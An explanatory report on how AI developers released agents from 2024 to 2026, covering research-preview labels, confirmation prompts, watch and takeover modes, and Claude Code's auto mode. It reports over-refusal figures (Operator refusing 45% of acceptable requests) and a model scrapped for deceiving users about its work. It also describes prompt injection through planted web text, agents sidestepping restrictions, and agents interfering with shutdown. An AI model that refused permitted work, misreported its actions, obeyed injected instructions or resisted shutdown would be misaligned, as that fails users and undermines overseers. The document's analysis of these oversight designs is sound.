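# Research-preview labels, confirmation prompts and disclaimers in AI agent launches

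## AI agents and the promise of human control

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as clicking, buying, sending messages or running code, to reach a goal set by a user. Most current agents are built on a language model, the technology behind chatbots like ChatGPT. From October 2024 onward, several large AI developers, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta, released agents or showed prototypes. They marketed the agents as able to get work done without constant help.

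The developers also attached caveats that qualify their promises about agents. The label "research preview" marks a product as unfinished and released early. Confirmation prompts pause an agent and ask the user to approve an action. Published warnings cover errors and attacks, and terms of use leave responsibility with the user. To judge whether these caveats worked, readers need to know how an agent carries out a task and what developers said about human control before they sold agents.

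### How an agent differs from a chatbot

When a chatbot gives a wrong answer, nothing happens until a person decides to act on it. An agent takes the action itself, so its mistakes can directly affect a bank balance or another person's inbox. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) also distinguishes agents from other AI systems by their actions in the world. It contrasts an image classifier, which only produces outputs, with a language model that has access to tools and could plan and book a holiday or send an email on a user's behalf.

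In late 2023, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues at OpenAI defined "agenticness" in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* as the degree to which a system can reach complex goals in complex environments, adapting as it goes, "with limited direct supervision". A car that can drive itself under certain conditions is more agentic than one that needs a driver's hands at all times. They saw no clear line between agents and GPT-4, then the model behind ChatGPT. Under this definition, limited supervision is part of what makes a system an agent, so a developer that promises close human control is holding back some of what the customer is paying for.

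A computer-use agent, one of the three kinds of agent that come up most often, works a whole computer through the screen, mouse and keyboard. Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) gives the example of filling out a form with data from the user's computer and the web. The model turns this into commands to check a spreadsheet, move the cursor to open a browser, go to the right pages and fill in the fields. On OSWorld, which measures the share of such tasks a system completes, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 14.9% when it worked from screenshots alone and 22.0% when it had more steps to finish. The next-best system scored 7.8%.

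A browsing agent does the same kind of work inside a web browser. OpenAI's Operator is one, and Google described Project Mariner as an early prototype that could take actions in Chrome.

A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, turns an instruction into code, runs the code, looks at the result and makes edits, often many times over. It acts by running commands and changing files, and a user without programming skills may find these actions hard to judge.

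Products increasingly combine these abilities. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* describes a single system that browses websites, runs code and produces slideshows and spreadsheets. OpenAI's "dots", the always-on agents it launched in September 2026, each have their own computer and work across the apps the user connects.

### Buying a pair of shoes

OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), a report on the product's risks and safeguards, uses buying a pair of shoes as its example of a task. The user types what they want. The agent looks at a screenshot of its browser, chooses an action such as clicking, scrolling or typing, carries it out and looks at the screen again. It needs no special connection to the shop's systems because, as OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) explains, the underlying model works with the same buttons, menus and text fields that people see.

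The agent first searches for shoes and compares them. The user can watch, but little is at stake because a bad choice costs nothing until someone buys the shoes.

But the search also exposes the agent to text written by strangers. A language model takes in the user's request and the contents of a web page in much the same form, and it cannot reliably distinguish the user's instructions from other text. In an attack called prompt injection, someone can plant text in a page, email or file that the agent mistakes for instructions. For instance, a shop's page might contain a line telling any AI shopper to enter the customer's card number on a different site. The agent might do so, though a human customer would ignore the line or never see it.

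Next the agent puts a pair in the basket and goes to the checkout page. The user can still stop the task here without being charged, or take over the browser and finish the order by hand.

OpenAI classed completing a purchase as a risky action and required the agent to ask for explicit confirmation first. This confirmation is the user's last chance to catch a mistake before it has consequences, but it only helps if the user notices the mistake, such as shoes in the wrong size or the wrong seller.

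Once an agent has made a payment, the user can only try to undo what it did. A user can usually return shoes, with some annoyance, but cannot take back a sent email. OpenAI ran its model without the safeguards on 100 prompts like those it expected from users, and counted 13 errors that caused some nuisance. The user could have reversed eight of them within a few minutes. The other five were to some degree irreversible or possibly severe, including an email to the wrong recipient and a wrongly dated reminder to take medication. OpenAI considered how easily an action could be reversed when it decided which actions needed a safeguard. It barred Operator from actions it judged too risky, such as buying or selling stocks, even if the user wanted them.

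### What developers had said about control

On May 16, 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified before a US Senate subcommittee. Senator Richard Blumenthal asked him for his "biggest nightmare" and suggested that it might be the loss of jobs. According to the hearing transcript, *Senate Hearing 118-037*, Altman answered that people should think of GPT-4 as "a tool, not a creature". He called it "a tool that people have a great deal of control over" and added that such systems were good at "tasks, not jobs". Fox News reported that he repeated "a tool, not a creature" that day when reporters asked how soon AI could become self-aware, and explained that it is tempting to treat the technology as if it were human.

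Altman was describing GPT-4, a model that mostly answered questions, and he made no commitment about later products, which limits how far the phrase can be held against OpenAI's agents. Another part of his testimony is more relevant to agents. He told the senators that users understand they "need to be responsible for verifying what the models say", but he worried that people would use their own judgment less and less as the models got better. He was talking about answers, which users can check at leisure, but they have less time to check an agent's actions.

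Altman's language changed once OpenAI had agents to sell. Willison's (2025) *Introducing Operator* quoted him defining agents as systems that "do work for you independently" and, once given a task, "go off and do it". CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* reported that, at the launch of dots in September 2026, he compared delegating to one with relying on "a high agency engineer or a chief of staff", which suggests someone who does a whole job rather than a tool for single tasks.

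The paper by Shavit and colleagues is a better standard than the testimony because it is about agents. It lists seven practices for keeping them safe and accountable, each followed by open questions. The wording is tentative, with many uses of "could" and "may". Shavit and colleagues presented the practices as building blocks for a public discussion, and warned that these alone would not fully address the risks of even the AI systems that existed then. They left out defenses against attackers who hijack an agent, although they expected hijacking to be a significant problem. So the paper is a proposal by OpenAI's staff rather than a pledge by the company, but it gives a detailed account, from inside a leading developer, of what human control over an agent would have to include.

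### Four parts of human control

The paper's proposals, together with its remarks on accountability, give four conditions that one can check against an actual product:

- The user approves important acts.
- The user can see what the agent is doing.
- The user can stop it.
- Someone answers for harm.

Shavit and colleagues reasoned that some decisions, such as large, irreversible financial transactions, are too important to delegate if there is even a small chance of error. They called requiring approval a standard way to limit egregious failures, but also listed its problems. Users may lack the context to understand what they are approving. Users who must approve many actions will review each one quickly, and one idea for keeping these reviews from becoming a "rubber stamp" was to set minimum review times. An agent might also get around a restriction. For example, an agent that is allowed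 to send email but not to buy things could persuade someone by email to make the purchase.

The user could see what the agent does by reading the reasoning it writes out as it works and by checking a ledger of the actions it has taken. A ledger slows the agent down less than approval does and can cover many more actions. But because the user reads it afterwards, Shavit and colleagues wanted actions covered only by a ledger to be easier to reverse. They trusted the written reasoning less, since models do not always base their decisions on it and it can grow too long for anyone to follow. An agent's account of its own work can also be false. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had scrapped a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it regularly deceived users about what it had and had not done, according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026).

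Shavit and colleagues described the ability to stop an agent as a crude but critical backstop. They suggested that rules could require the company running an agent to let the user shut it down at any time, either entirely or for one category of action, for example by withdrawing its access to financial credentials. They said the shutdown should also stop any further agents that the first one has started, and that the agent should not be able to interfere with the shutdown. Stopping is harder when a task is half done, as when a user turns off an agent that is arranging a meeting of five people and has already sent two invitations. The paper proposes that the agent prepare a fallback in advance, such as a message telling the two invitees that the meeting may not take place.

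The paper calls it important that "at least one human entity" be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm that an agent causes, but it makes no strong recommendation on how to divide the responsibility. The entity can be a company, but not an AI system on its own. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, and it buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. Each of the four parties involved can blame the others: the developer could have made the model more reliable, the company operating the agent could have required approval, the user could have withheld the power to purchase, and the airline could have insisted on a human buyer's consent.

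In *Practices for Governing Agentic Systems*, a talk about the paper, Shavit (2024) added a real case in which Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about a bereavement discount. The airline argued unsuccessfully that the chatbot itself was responsible. With consumer agents, there are often fewer parties who could be held responsible, since a company like OpenAI both develops the model and runs the product. Shavit and colleagues thought responsibility could also depend on the setting. If an agent makes medical diagnoses in a hospital, more of the responsibility may fall on the doctor using it, but perhaps more should fall on the company if it markets the agent to consumers as a personal diagnostic tool.

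The tentative wording had gone by the time agents were on sale. When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, it told users "you're always in control" and explained that the product asks permission before "actions of consequence" and that users can interrupt it, take over the browser or stop a task at any point. In introducing Presence, its agents for businesses, OpenAI (2026) referred to "approved actions" and assured customers that they would not be "giving up control". OpenAI's *Introducing dots* has one section headed "Dots can work on their own" and another headed "You're always in control".

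What the user controls had also shifted a little. In OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), the user gives a dot its goals and defines in advance what it may do alone. Some acts still need the user's approval. In OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot detects, without being asked, that a television the user bought has become $300 cheaper and checks the shop's price-match policy. It then starts a refund request once the user approves.

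### Main launches, October 2024 to December 2026

Coding agents reached customers both as standalone products and as parts of other products. By October 2024, the software company Replit was using Anthropic's computer use capability to develop a feature that tests apps while Replit's coding agent builds them. OpenAI later based its workspace agents, which teams build and share, on Codex. According to Neowin's *OpenAI launches autonomous Workspace Agents in ChatGPT*, these agents run in the cloud and keep working while the user is away.

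- October 22, 2024: Anthropic opens computer use to developers, as a public beta.
- December 2024: Google shows Project Mariner among the agent prototypes that accompany its new model, announced by Hassabis (2024), in *Introducing Gemini 2.0*.
- January 23, 2025: OpenAI releases Operator to Pro subscribers in the United States, as a research preview, with OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025).
- July 17, 2025: OpenAI folds Operator into ChatGPT agent.
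- July 22, 2026: OpenAI introduces Presence, for companies' customer service and internal work.
- Late September 2026: Mark Zuckerberg promotes Muse, Meta's free consumer agent, which Meta plans to fund by taking a cut of transactions.
- September 29, 2026: OpenAI launches dots for paying ChatGPT users.
- December 2, 2026: OpenAI extends dots to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide.

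## What "research preview" means

When OpenAI announced Operator, it explained that "research preview" meant the agent "has limitations and will evolve based on user feedback". A research preview is therefore an early, unfinished product that the developer releases partly to learn what happens when people try it. Anthropic has put the same label on many of its agents.

A developer can use the "research preview" label to limit who gets the product, warn that it is unfinished, collect reports of failures, and lower buyers' expectations. Limiting access and collecting reports can reduce the harm an agent does, while the warning and lowered expectations only change what users know about the product. Developers have often kept the label after they stopped using it for one or more of these purposes.

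### Related labels

Software companies used such labels to rank features by maturity before anyone sold AI agents. *Feature maturity levels*, from the data analysis software company Lightdash, describes a typical set. Only Lightdash's own team and a few partner companies can use "experimental" features, which may be incomplete or unstable. Customers can use "beta" features, but Lightdash advises them not to build irreversible workflows around these features.

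Anthropic's *Features overview* for developers, as of June 2026, defined a beta feature as one that Anthropic used to gather feedback. It could change significantly or disappear, and Anthropic did not guarantee it for ongoing production use, meaning work that a business depends on. A generally available feature was stable, fully supported and recommended for production. Anthropic could add a qualifier to a beta label, as in "beta: research preview", to mark narrower availability or extra constraints, so a research preview was a more restricted kind of beta.

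A public beta is open to anyone in the intended group. Anthropic released computer use as a public beta for developers, who could reach it through Anthropic's service or through Amazon's and Google's clouds. A prototype, such as Google's Project Mariner, commits a company to less than any of these, because the company doesn't have to turn it into a product.

In practice the terms overlap. Anthropic called computer use both a public beta and "experimental". News coverage described its browser extension, Claude in Chrome, as a research preview, while Anthropic's release notes described it as "experimental", and it became a beta three months later. The meaning of "beta" also varied a little. Anthropic's *Features overview* promised notice of disruptive changes, but its *Beta headers* warned developers that such changes could come without notice.

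### From DALL·E 2 to ChatGPT

OpenAI was using the label by spring 2022, for its image generator DALL·E 2. The preview started with 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022). Analytics India Magazine's *Why is OpenAI slow in releasing its innovation to public* reported that OpenAI capped the number of users at 400 so that staff could review the images and study possible misuse.

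In May 2022, OpenAI began adding up to 1,000 people a week from a waitlist to the DALL·E 2 research preview. Jang (2022) reported in *DALL·E 2 research preview update* that users had created over 3 million images so far. OpenAI's systems and users had flagged less than 0.05% of downloaded or publicly shared images, and human reviewers confirmed about 30% of those flags as violations of the company's rules. OpenAI had also asked early users not to share realistic images of faces and to report problematic results.

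The label served all four purposes in this preview, which ended in July 2022, when OpenAI invited a million people and started charging for extra images. *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022) lists changes based on lessons from the preview, including more accurate content filters and a block on uploading realistic faces. Another change made the people in generated images more diverse. *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* reports that, in OpenAI's internal evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say that the images showed people of diverse backgrounds after the change.

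OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, under the same label, but to the public instead of a small audience. OpenAI (2022) made it free "during the research preview," listed limitations such as plausible but incorrect answers, and asked users to report harmful answers. It also ran a feedback contest with prizes of up to $500 in credits. Altman called the product "very much a research release" in a thread that Willison (2025) quoted. The label was meant to help gather feedback and avoid overselling the product, according to MIT Technology Review's *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (2023).

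OpenAI's staff seem to have meant this sincerely. Willison (2023) quotes a report that some of them bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. ChatGPT reached a million users within five days. "Low-key research preview" became a joke inside the company, and employees printed it on laptop stickers. The label did not keep the audience small, and ChatGPT quickly reached 100 million active users, as Capital Brief's *From accident to US$86 billion startup* recounted a year later.

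### Limiting who gets the product

OpenAI went back to a restricted audience with Operator, limiting it to US subscribers to the $200-a-month ChatGPT Pro plan, according to BGR's *New ChatGPT Agent AI Is Now Available To Plus Users Worldwide*. OpenAI explained in Operator's system card that a limited group would let it monitor real use closely, strengthen safeguards and deal with emerging risks "before broader release".

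On March 11, 2025, OpenAI also gave selected developers access to Operator's model to build their own products, under the name "computer-use-preview". OpenAI said it chose the cautious name because the model made more mistakes outside a browser, an attacker who hijacked it could do more damage on a user's own computer, and developers could misuse it on a larger scale, for instance to send spam.

OpenAI chose the first DALL·E 2 users partly because it trusted them, but anyone in the United States who paid for Pro could use Operator. A high price limits the number of users, but it doesn't select for people who are careful or good at spotting mistakes.

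Claude in Chrome is the clearest example of a gradual rollout. It started with 1,000 subscribers to Anthropic's Max plan, which costs $100 to $200 a month, and a waitlist for others, according to a news item carried by OurCrowd. According to Anthropic's *Release notes*, the company expanded access to 10,000 Max users after three weeks, to everyone left on the Max waitlist two weeks after that, to all Max subscribers in November 2025, and to all paying customers by December 18, about 16 weeks after the start.

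Anthropic moved much faster with Cowork, its agent for office work. Max subscribers with Macs got the research preview on January 12, 2026, and subscribers to the cheaper Pro plan got it on January 16. Anthropic could catch an obvious fault in four days, but probably couldn't find and fix rare ones.

### Saying the product is unfinished

Users can't tell from a label alone what might go wrong, and the more useful warnings came in the text around it. When Anthropic launched computer use, it described the feature as "at times cumbersome and error-prone", noted that Claude had trouble with scrolling, dragging and zooming, and encouraged developers to start with low-risk tasks. OpenAI told users that Operator struggled with slideshows and calendars. Users can act on such warnings by doing those tasks by hand or checking the agent's work more carefully.

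OpenAI kept changing Operator during the preview. On May 23, 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that it was replacing the agent's GPT-4o-based model with one based on o3, a newer model. The company had given the new version extra training on when to ask for confirmation and when to refuse. "Unfinished" was an accurate description of Operator, and what users had learned about the old model's mistakes might not apply to the new one.

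A product can also leave research preview while some of its features remain in it. On March 23, 2026, Anthropic added computer use to Cowork as a research preview. VentureBeat's *Anthropic's Claude can now control your Mac* described how the feature lets Claude click buttons, open applications and type on a user's Mac while the user is away. When Cowork became generally available on April 9, customers could easily miss that computer use, one of its most powerful features, was still in preview.

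### Collecting reports of failures

A developer that releases a product to learn from it should be able to say what it learned. OpenAI did this for DALL·E 2 but shared less about Operator. When it introduced ChatGPT agent, OpenAI reported that many requests people had made to Operator were better suited to deep research, its tool for writing long reports from online sources. It also said it had strengthened the controls from Operator's preview, but it gave no count of the mistakes or attacks the preview had revealed. OpenAI may well have studied these internally, though outsiders can't tell from the announcement how much the preview contributed to the safeguards.

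In Claude Code's auto mode, a second AI system allows or blocks the agent's actions in place of the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares sessions in which users approved actions themselves with sessions in auto mode. The sessions dated from May and June 2026, when auto mode was still a preview, and came only from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data.

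A preview is supposed to produce this kind of evidence, but Anthropic published it on August 7, four weeks after making auto mode generally available. Customers could use the results to decide whether to keep auto mode on, but the results came too late to help them judge whether it was ready to leave the preview.

### Lowering what buyers may expect

Business customers pay attention to these labels because the labels suggest how much they can rely on a product. OpenAI's coding agent Codex was a research preview from May 2025 and became generally available on October 6. OpenAI's *Codex is now generally available* (2025) announced the change along with an integration with the messaging app Slack, tools for building Codex into other software, and new controls for administrators. According to VentureBeat's *The most important OpenAI announcement you probably missed at DevDay 2025* (2025), the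 change made Codex a "fully supported product" and signaled that it was ready for critical work at large companies.

By then, daily use of Codex had grown tenfold since August, according to OpenAI figures in Neowin's *OpenAI Codex hits general availability with new Slack integration* (2025). So the preview label doesn't seem to have put off many users, at least among software developers, who are used to working with unfinished tools.

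Developers sometimes encouraged this reliance. Axios' *Anthropic's Claude advances on more office worker tasks* (2026) raised the common complaint that AI tools produce work full of mistakes that people have to fix. Anthropic responded that Cowork used the same architecture as Claude Code, which engineers relied on for production work and would not trust if its output needed constant cleanup. This sales pitch raised the expectations that the company's "research preview" label lowered. A buyer could reasonably have given the pitch more weight than the label, since the pitch directly addressed the quality of the work.

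### ChatGPT agent drops the label

OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July 2025, 175 days after Operator, and did not call it a research preview. In the announcement, the company used that term only for Operator, whose separate site it planned to close within weeks. It described only ChatGPT agent's slideshow feature as a beta. Even without the research-preview label, OpenAI warned that the agent was "in its early stages" and could make mistakes.

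At the same time, OpenAI expanded access to Pro, Plus and Team subscribers, with 400 messages a month for Pro and 40 for the others. It added Enterprise and Edu customers on August 8 (OpenAI, *ChatGPT agent*, 2025).

OpenAI ended the preview even though it acknowledged that ChatGPT agent's "overall risk profile is higher" than Operator's. The risk was higher despite stronger safeguards because ChatGPT agent had more tools and more users. The *ChatGPT agent System Card* lists "broader user reach" among the new risks. OpenAI was willing to accept more risk in return for a more capable product and a larger audience. That can be a reasonable choice, but customers could not have learned of it from the missing label.

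### Auto mode goes from preview to default

Auto mode went further than any of these products, since Anthropic turned it from a preview into the standard setting. It is part of Claude Code, an agent that began as a preview on February 24, 2025 (Willison, 2025, *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*). By default, Claude Code asked users to approve every command and file change. Anthropic built auto mode to let users run longer tasks with fewer interruptions.

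- March 24, 2026: Anthropic releases auto mode as a research preview for customers on its Team plan, with Enterprise customers and developers to follow within days.
- July 10: Auto mode becomes generally available to all Claude Code users.
- August 7: Anthropic announces that auto mode will become the default and publishes its test results.
- August 14: New sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans start in auto mode, unless the user or an administrator has fixed a different setting.
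- October 22: Anthropic announces that auto mode will become the default in most Claude apps for the same plans the following week.

Auto mode went from preview to default in 143 days, less time than Operator spent as a preview. Becoming the default matters more than general availability in one respect, because it reaches people who have never thought about the setting, while those who used auto mode during the preview had chosen to turn it on. Individual subscribers had a week's notice. Auto mode stayed optional for Enterprise customers at first, to give their administrators time to review the change.

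Anthropic's advice became narrower after the preview. *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) warned that the automated check might let some risky actions through, and recommended using auto mode in isolated environments, where a mistake can't reach anything important. When Anthropic announced the new default, it acknowledged that some risk remained and advised users to review Claude's actions themselves when making high-stakes changes to production systems. By then it had tests to support more confidence than it had in March. But the automated check still sometimes made mistakes, the same basic problem that had prompted the caution in the original preview.

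### Agent launches by label

The table covers launches by OpenAI and Anthropic. Most dates for Anthropic's products come from its release notes, which run to November 12, 2026. Quartz (2026) also described Claude Tag, an agent that works in a company's Slack channels, as a research preview. Claude Duet is a separate app in which Claude works proactively.

| Product | Label at launch | Launch date | First users | What happened to the label |
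|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer use for developers | Public beta | Oct 22, 2024 | Developers | Still a beta in June 2026 |
| Operator | Research preview | Jan 23, 2025 | Pro subscribers in the US | Ended when ChatGPT agent replaced the product, from July 17, 2025 |
| Codex | Research preview | May 2025 | Software developers | Generally available Oct 6, 2025, with new administrator controls |
| ChatGPT agent | None | July 17, 2025 | Pro, Plus and Team subscribers | Not applicable |
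| Claude in Chrome | Research preview | Aug 26, 2025 | 1,000 Max subscribers | A beta by Nov 24, 2025, "after months of testing" |
| Cowork | Research preview | Jan 12, 2026 | Max subscribers with Macs | Generally available Apr 9, 2026, with new access controls for companies |
| Computer use in Cowork and Claude Code | Research preview | Mar 23, 2026 | Pro and Max subscribers | No change in the release notes |
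| Auto mode | Research preview | Mar 24, 2026 | Team customers | Generally available July 10, 2026; no reason in the one-line update |
| Claude Tag | Research preview | June 23, 2026 | Team and Enterprise customers | No change in the release notes |
| Claude Duet | Research preview | Oct 21, 2026 | Pro and Max subscribers | No change in the release notes |

The label is a poor guide to how long a product will stay unfinished. Computer use for developers was still in beta about 20 months after launch, while Cowork, which Anthropic sells to office workers with no technical training, went from preview to general availability in 87 days. When AI developers explained why they removed a label, they mostly cited new features and controls. Those matter to companies that manage many users, but they don't show how often an agent makes mistakes.

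### What would end a preview

No developer in these cases appears to have published, in advance, a measurable condition for ending its preview. OpenAI came closest in its Operator announcement, where it promised wider access "once we are confident in its safety and usability at scale". Safety and usability are the right subjects for such a condition, but OpenAI alone would decide when it was confident, and nobody outside the company could check. Jang had described a similar plan for DALL·E 2, with access growing as OpenAI gained confidence in its safety system.

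Anthropic's announcements of computer use and auto mode set no condition. Its general definitions also left this open, since Anthropic said that a feature could start at any level and skip stages.

Developers can set conditions in advance. Under the rules OpenAI applied to Operator, it could release only models that scored "medium" or lower, after safeguards, on four severe risks, including help with biological weapons and cyberattacks. Operator met that condition. OpenAI set no similar condition for everyday failures, such as buying the wrong item or sending an email to the wrong person, even though it had measured some of these before the launch. It could have promised, for example, to keep the preview label until Operator's rate of irreversible errors fell below a stated level.

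A developer may have reasons not to make such a promise. It may not know at the start which failures will matter most, and it might focus on a fixed target while neglecting other problems. It could deal with this by revising the condition in public as it learns more, so that customers would at least know what had changed and why.

### The case for staged release

OpenAI calls its approach "iterative deployment". It releases a system early to a limited extent, learns from its use, improves it and then widens access. OpenAI argues that tests before a release can't reveal everything. The outside testers who tried to break Operator's safeguards were told to avoid tasks that could cause real harm, and they sometimes used mock websites and emails, so OpenAI acknowledged that their findings might not capture the worst risks in real use.

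A research preview can reveal rare mistakes that a small test would probably miss. Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake once in every 10,000 tasks. A test of 100 tasks has only about a 1% chance of revealing it. If users run 50,000 tasks during a preview, the mistake will probably happen around five times, which may be enough for the developer to notice. If the agent went straight to an audience that ran a million tasks a day, it would make the mistake about 100 times a day until someone fixed it.

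The benefit depends on someone noticing the five cases and the developer fixing the cause before expanding. OpenAI's cap on DALL·E 2 users made sense because the company matched the number of users to the number of images its staff could review. Cowork's first stage lasted four days, which leaves little time for this, so it is hard to justify as a safety measure, although it may have helped Anthropic manage demand.

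Some problems stay hidden while the audience is small. Criminals have little reason to design attacks for an agent with a few thousand users, but much more reason once it has millions. Early users who pay $200 a month for an AI product also probably know more about its weaknesses than the average customer, and may catch errors that others would miss. So a preview with few reported problems is only weak evidence that a wide release will go well, and a developer needs to keep monitoring for problems after removing the label.

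### When customers pay for the research

Critics can object that a paid product with a large audience is no longer research. In ordinary research, an investigator has a question, chooses participants who can help answer it and reports the results. In a paid preview, customers pay to take part, use the product for their own work and rarely learn what the developer found. On this view, the label lets a company sell a product while avoiding the standards people apply to finished ones.

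OpenAI's history gives the objection some support. Its early previews were free. The company began charging for DALL·E 2 when it moved the product to beta, and ChatGPT was free during its research preview. Later, both OpenAI and Anthropic sold early access to unfinished agents. By 2025, OpenAI included Operator's preview in its most expensive consumer plan. Anthropic offered Claude in Chrome and Cowork first to subscribers who paid at least $100 a month.

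Defenders of paid previews can reply that a preview can charge users and still be research, as long as the developer studies what happens and acts on it. Agents cost a lot to run, and a high price is one way to keep the first group small. A preview with a large audience can also be research, because rare failures only show up when many people use a product.

That reply is more convincing for some products than for others. Anthropic expanded Claude in Chrome in steps over several months, and it studied real sessions from auto mode's preview. OpenAI limited Operator's audience for almost six months and replaced its model during that time. The reply is weaker for ChatGPT, which had no limit on its audience, and for Cowork, whose first group had exclusive access for four days. Developers could strengthen it by publishing what went wrong during a preview and what they fixed before expanding access,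 as OpenAI did for DALL·E 2 while the product was still free.

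## Confirmation prompts and supervised modes

A confirmation prompt gives users a chance to stop an agent from making the mistakes that a "research preview" label warns about. For some actions, developers go further and either have the user do the step by hand, require the user to keep watching, or train the agent to refuse the task.

OpenAI's Operator is a useful example because it used all of these controls and OpenAI published test results for several of them. OpenAI's later agents kept some of the controls and changed others, partly because users can't watch an agent that works while they are away.

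### Sorting tasks and actions by risk

Before training an agent to ask for approval, a developer has to decide what the agent should ask about. OpenAI distinguished tasks, which are the goals users give Operator, from actions, which are the steps Operator takes to reach them. It needed to consider both, because a fairly harmless task like buying shoes includes one risky action, the payment, while trading stocks is a risky task even if each click looks ordinary.

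OpenAI then rated tasks and actions by how much harm they could cause to the user or to others, and by how easily someone could undo that harm. Operator treated them differently depending on the risk:

- Operator could search for products, compare them and go to the checkout page without asking.
- It had to ask before completing a purchase, sending an email or deleting a calendar event.
- On sensitive sites such as email services, it could only work while the user was watching.
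- It handed the browser to the user when a site required a password or payment details.
- It refused banking transactions, stock trades and high-stakes decisions.

OpenAI generally wanted Operator to ask before finalizing any action that would "affect the state of the world", but it isn't always clear which actions do. For instance, some websites record what a visitor types into a form before the visitor submits it, so an agent can give away a home address without finalizing anything. OpenAI tested ChatGPT agent for this risk by hand on eight tasks where it was likely to reveal private data by mistake, and the agent passed all eight. Such a small test can show that the agent handles obvious cases, but not how often it fails in ordinary use.

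### Training the agent to ask

A written policy alone doesn't teach a model to ask for approval. OpenAI trained Operator's model with supervised learning, in which a model imitates examples, and reinforcement learning, in which it gets rewards for good results. For the model that replaced it in May 2025, OpenAI added examples of when to ask and when to refuse. One example might show a finished email and the agent asking the user before sending it. Other examples would need to show the agent taking harmless actions without asking, or the model could learn to ask about everything.

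This training makes the model very likely to ask for approval, but doesn't guarantee it. If the model fails to recognize that an action needs approval, it may press "Send" without asking. OpenAI therefore put some controls, including watch mode and a block on certain websites, in the software around the model, where they keep working even when the model makes a mistake.

The model also writes the confirmation prompt. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks Operator to delete all the emails with a certain Gmail label. Operator selects the emails and asks for confirmation before deleting them. The message would probably read the same if Operator had selected the wrong emails, because a model that hasn't detected its mistake will describe the task as if it had gone well. To catch the mistake, the user has to check the inbox as well as the message.

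Some mistakes aren't visible when the agent asks for confirmation. A user can spot a wrong recipient in a draft email, but can't tell from a checkout page that the agent overlooked a cheaper seller ten minutes earlier.

Confirmations can also help against prompt injection. If text planted on a web page leads the agent to try to email the user's data to a stranger, the unexpected approval request may surprise the user, who can then say no. OpenAI counted confirmations, refusals and watch mode as basic layers of defense against these attacks, along with a separate monitor that could pause Operator when something on the screen looked suspicious.

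### Takeover mode for passwords and payment details

When a website requires a password, asking the user for approval isn't enough, because the agent has to know the password to type it. According to ITPro's *OpenAI unveils its Operator agent to help users automate tasks*, OpenAI trained Operator to ask for the user's input at critical points like this one. In OpenAI's "takeover mode", the user took control of Operator's browser, typed the password or card number and handed control back.

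Takeover mode keeps secrets out of the conversation with the agent and ensures that the user is present at the login, but it does not limit what the agent does afterwards. Once the user has logged in to an email account, the agent can read and send messages there with the user's full authority. The user then relies on confirmation prompts and watch mode for protection.

### Refusing banking tasks

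OpenAI trained Operator to refuse harmful requests, such as an order for regulated chemicals. It also trained Operator to refuse some legitimate requests, such as paying a bill by bank transfer, because a mistake could do too much harm.

OpenAI described this as a choice for an "early stage", which suggests it expected to relax the rule as its agents improved. On artificial test cases, Operator refused 94% of the banking tasks and high-stakes decisions it should have refused. In the other 6%, the user would have had to rely on the remaining safeguards.

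A cautious model also turns down harmless requests. In a test OpenAI had developed for ChatGPT, Operator refused 45% of acceptable requests, compared with 10% for GPT-4o. OpenAI acknowledged tuning Operator to be especially careful. On a separate test of agent tasks, OpenAI later found that its new model of May 2025 reduced wrongful refusals from 30% to 13%, while refusals of harmful tasks stayed the same or rose.

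### Watch mode

OpenAI used watch mode in Operator for certain sites, such as email services, that were too useful to block but where a single wrong click could expose private information. On these sites, Operator paused automatically if the user became inactive or left the page. It then showed a message explaining that the site handled sensitive data and let the user keep the task paused or monitor it.

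OpenAI listed watch mode among its safeguards for ChatGPT agent, partly as a backup for cases where the agent fails to ask for confirmation when it should. If the agent starts to send an email without asking, a user who is watching might still stop it in time.

Supervised modes depend on the user paying attention, which the software can't really check. It can detect that the page is open and that the user has recently been active, but someone can move the mouse now and then while thinking about something else. The user also has to react quickly, since an agent may need only a second to click a button.

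OpenAI changed the details of watch mode for ChatGPT agent. It came on when the agent was working in a sensitive setting, such as a logged-in email or bank account, and stayed on for the rest of the task. The user therefore still had to supervise if the agent read something private in an inbox and then moved to a less sensitive site where it could reveal what it had read. But watch mode only applied when the agent used its visual browser. The agent could also reach some of the user's data through direct connections to apps, which watch mode presumably did not cover.

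Watch mode removes much of the benefit of having an agent, because a user who has to watch it sort their email saves some effort but little time.

### What OpenAI's tests found

OpenAI ran the tests below between January and July 2025 on models it has since replaced. The tests are still valuable as a record of what a developer measured before releasing an agent.

In OpenAI's first test, Operator's model made 13 errors in 100 tasks without safeguards, eight of them easy to reverse. The other five were the misdirected email, the wrongly dated medication reminder, a wrong item in a food delivery order, and two cases in which the agent removed labels from many emails at once. Because the test covered only 100 tasks, the true rate of such serious errors could plausibly have been from about 2% to 11%.

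OpenAI then tested whether the trained model asked for approval when it should. On 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action, the model's average confirmation recall (the share of actions needing approval for which it asked) was 92%. OpenAI estimated that confirmations reduced the risk from mistakes by about 90%.

OpenAI repeated the confirmation test in May 2025. In July, it published figures for ChatGPT agent next to new figures for both versions of Operator:

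| Agent | Recall at its own release | Recall in the July 2025 comparison | Refusal of high-stakes financial tasks, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator, GPT-4o version (January 2025) | 92% | 90.8% | 92% |
| Operator, o3 version (May 2025) | 94% | 92.1% | 98% |
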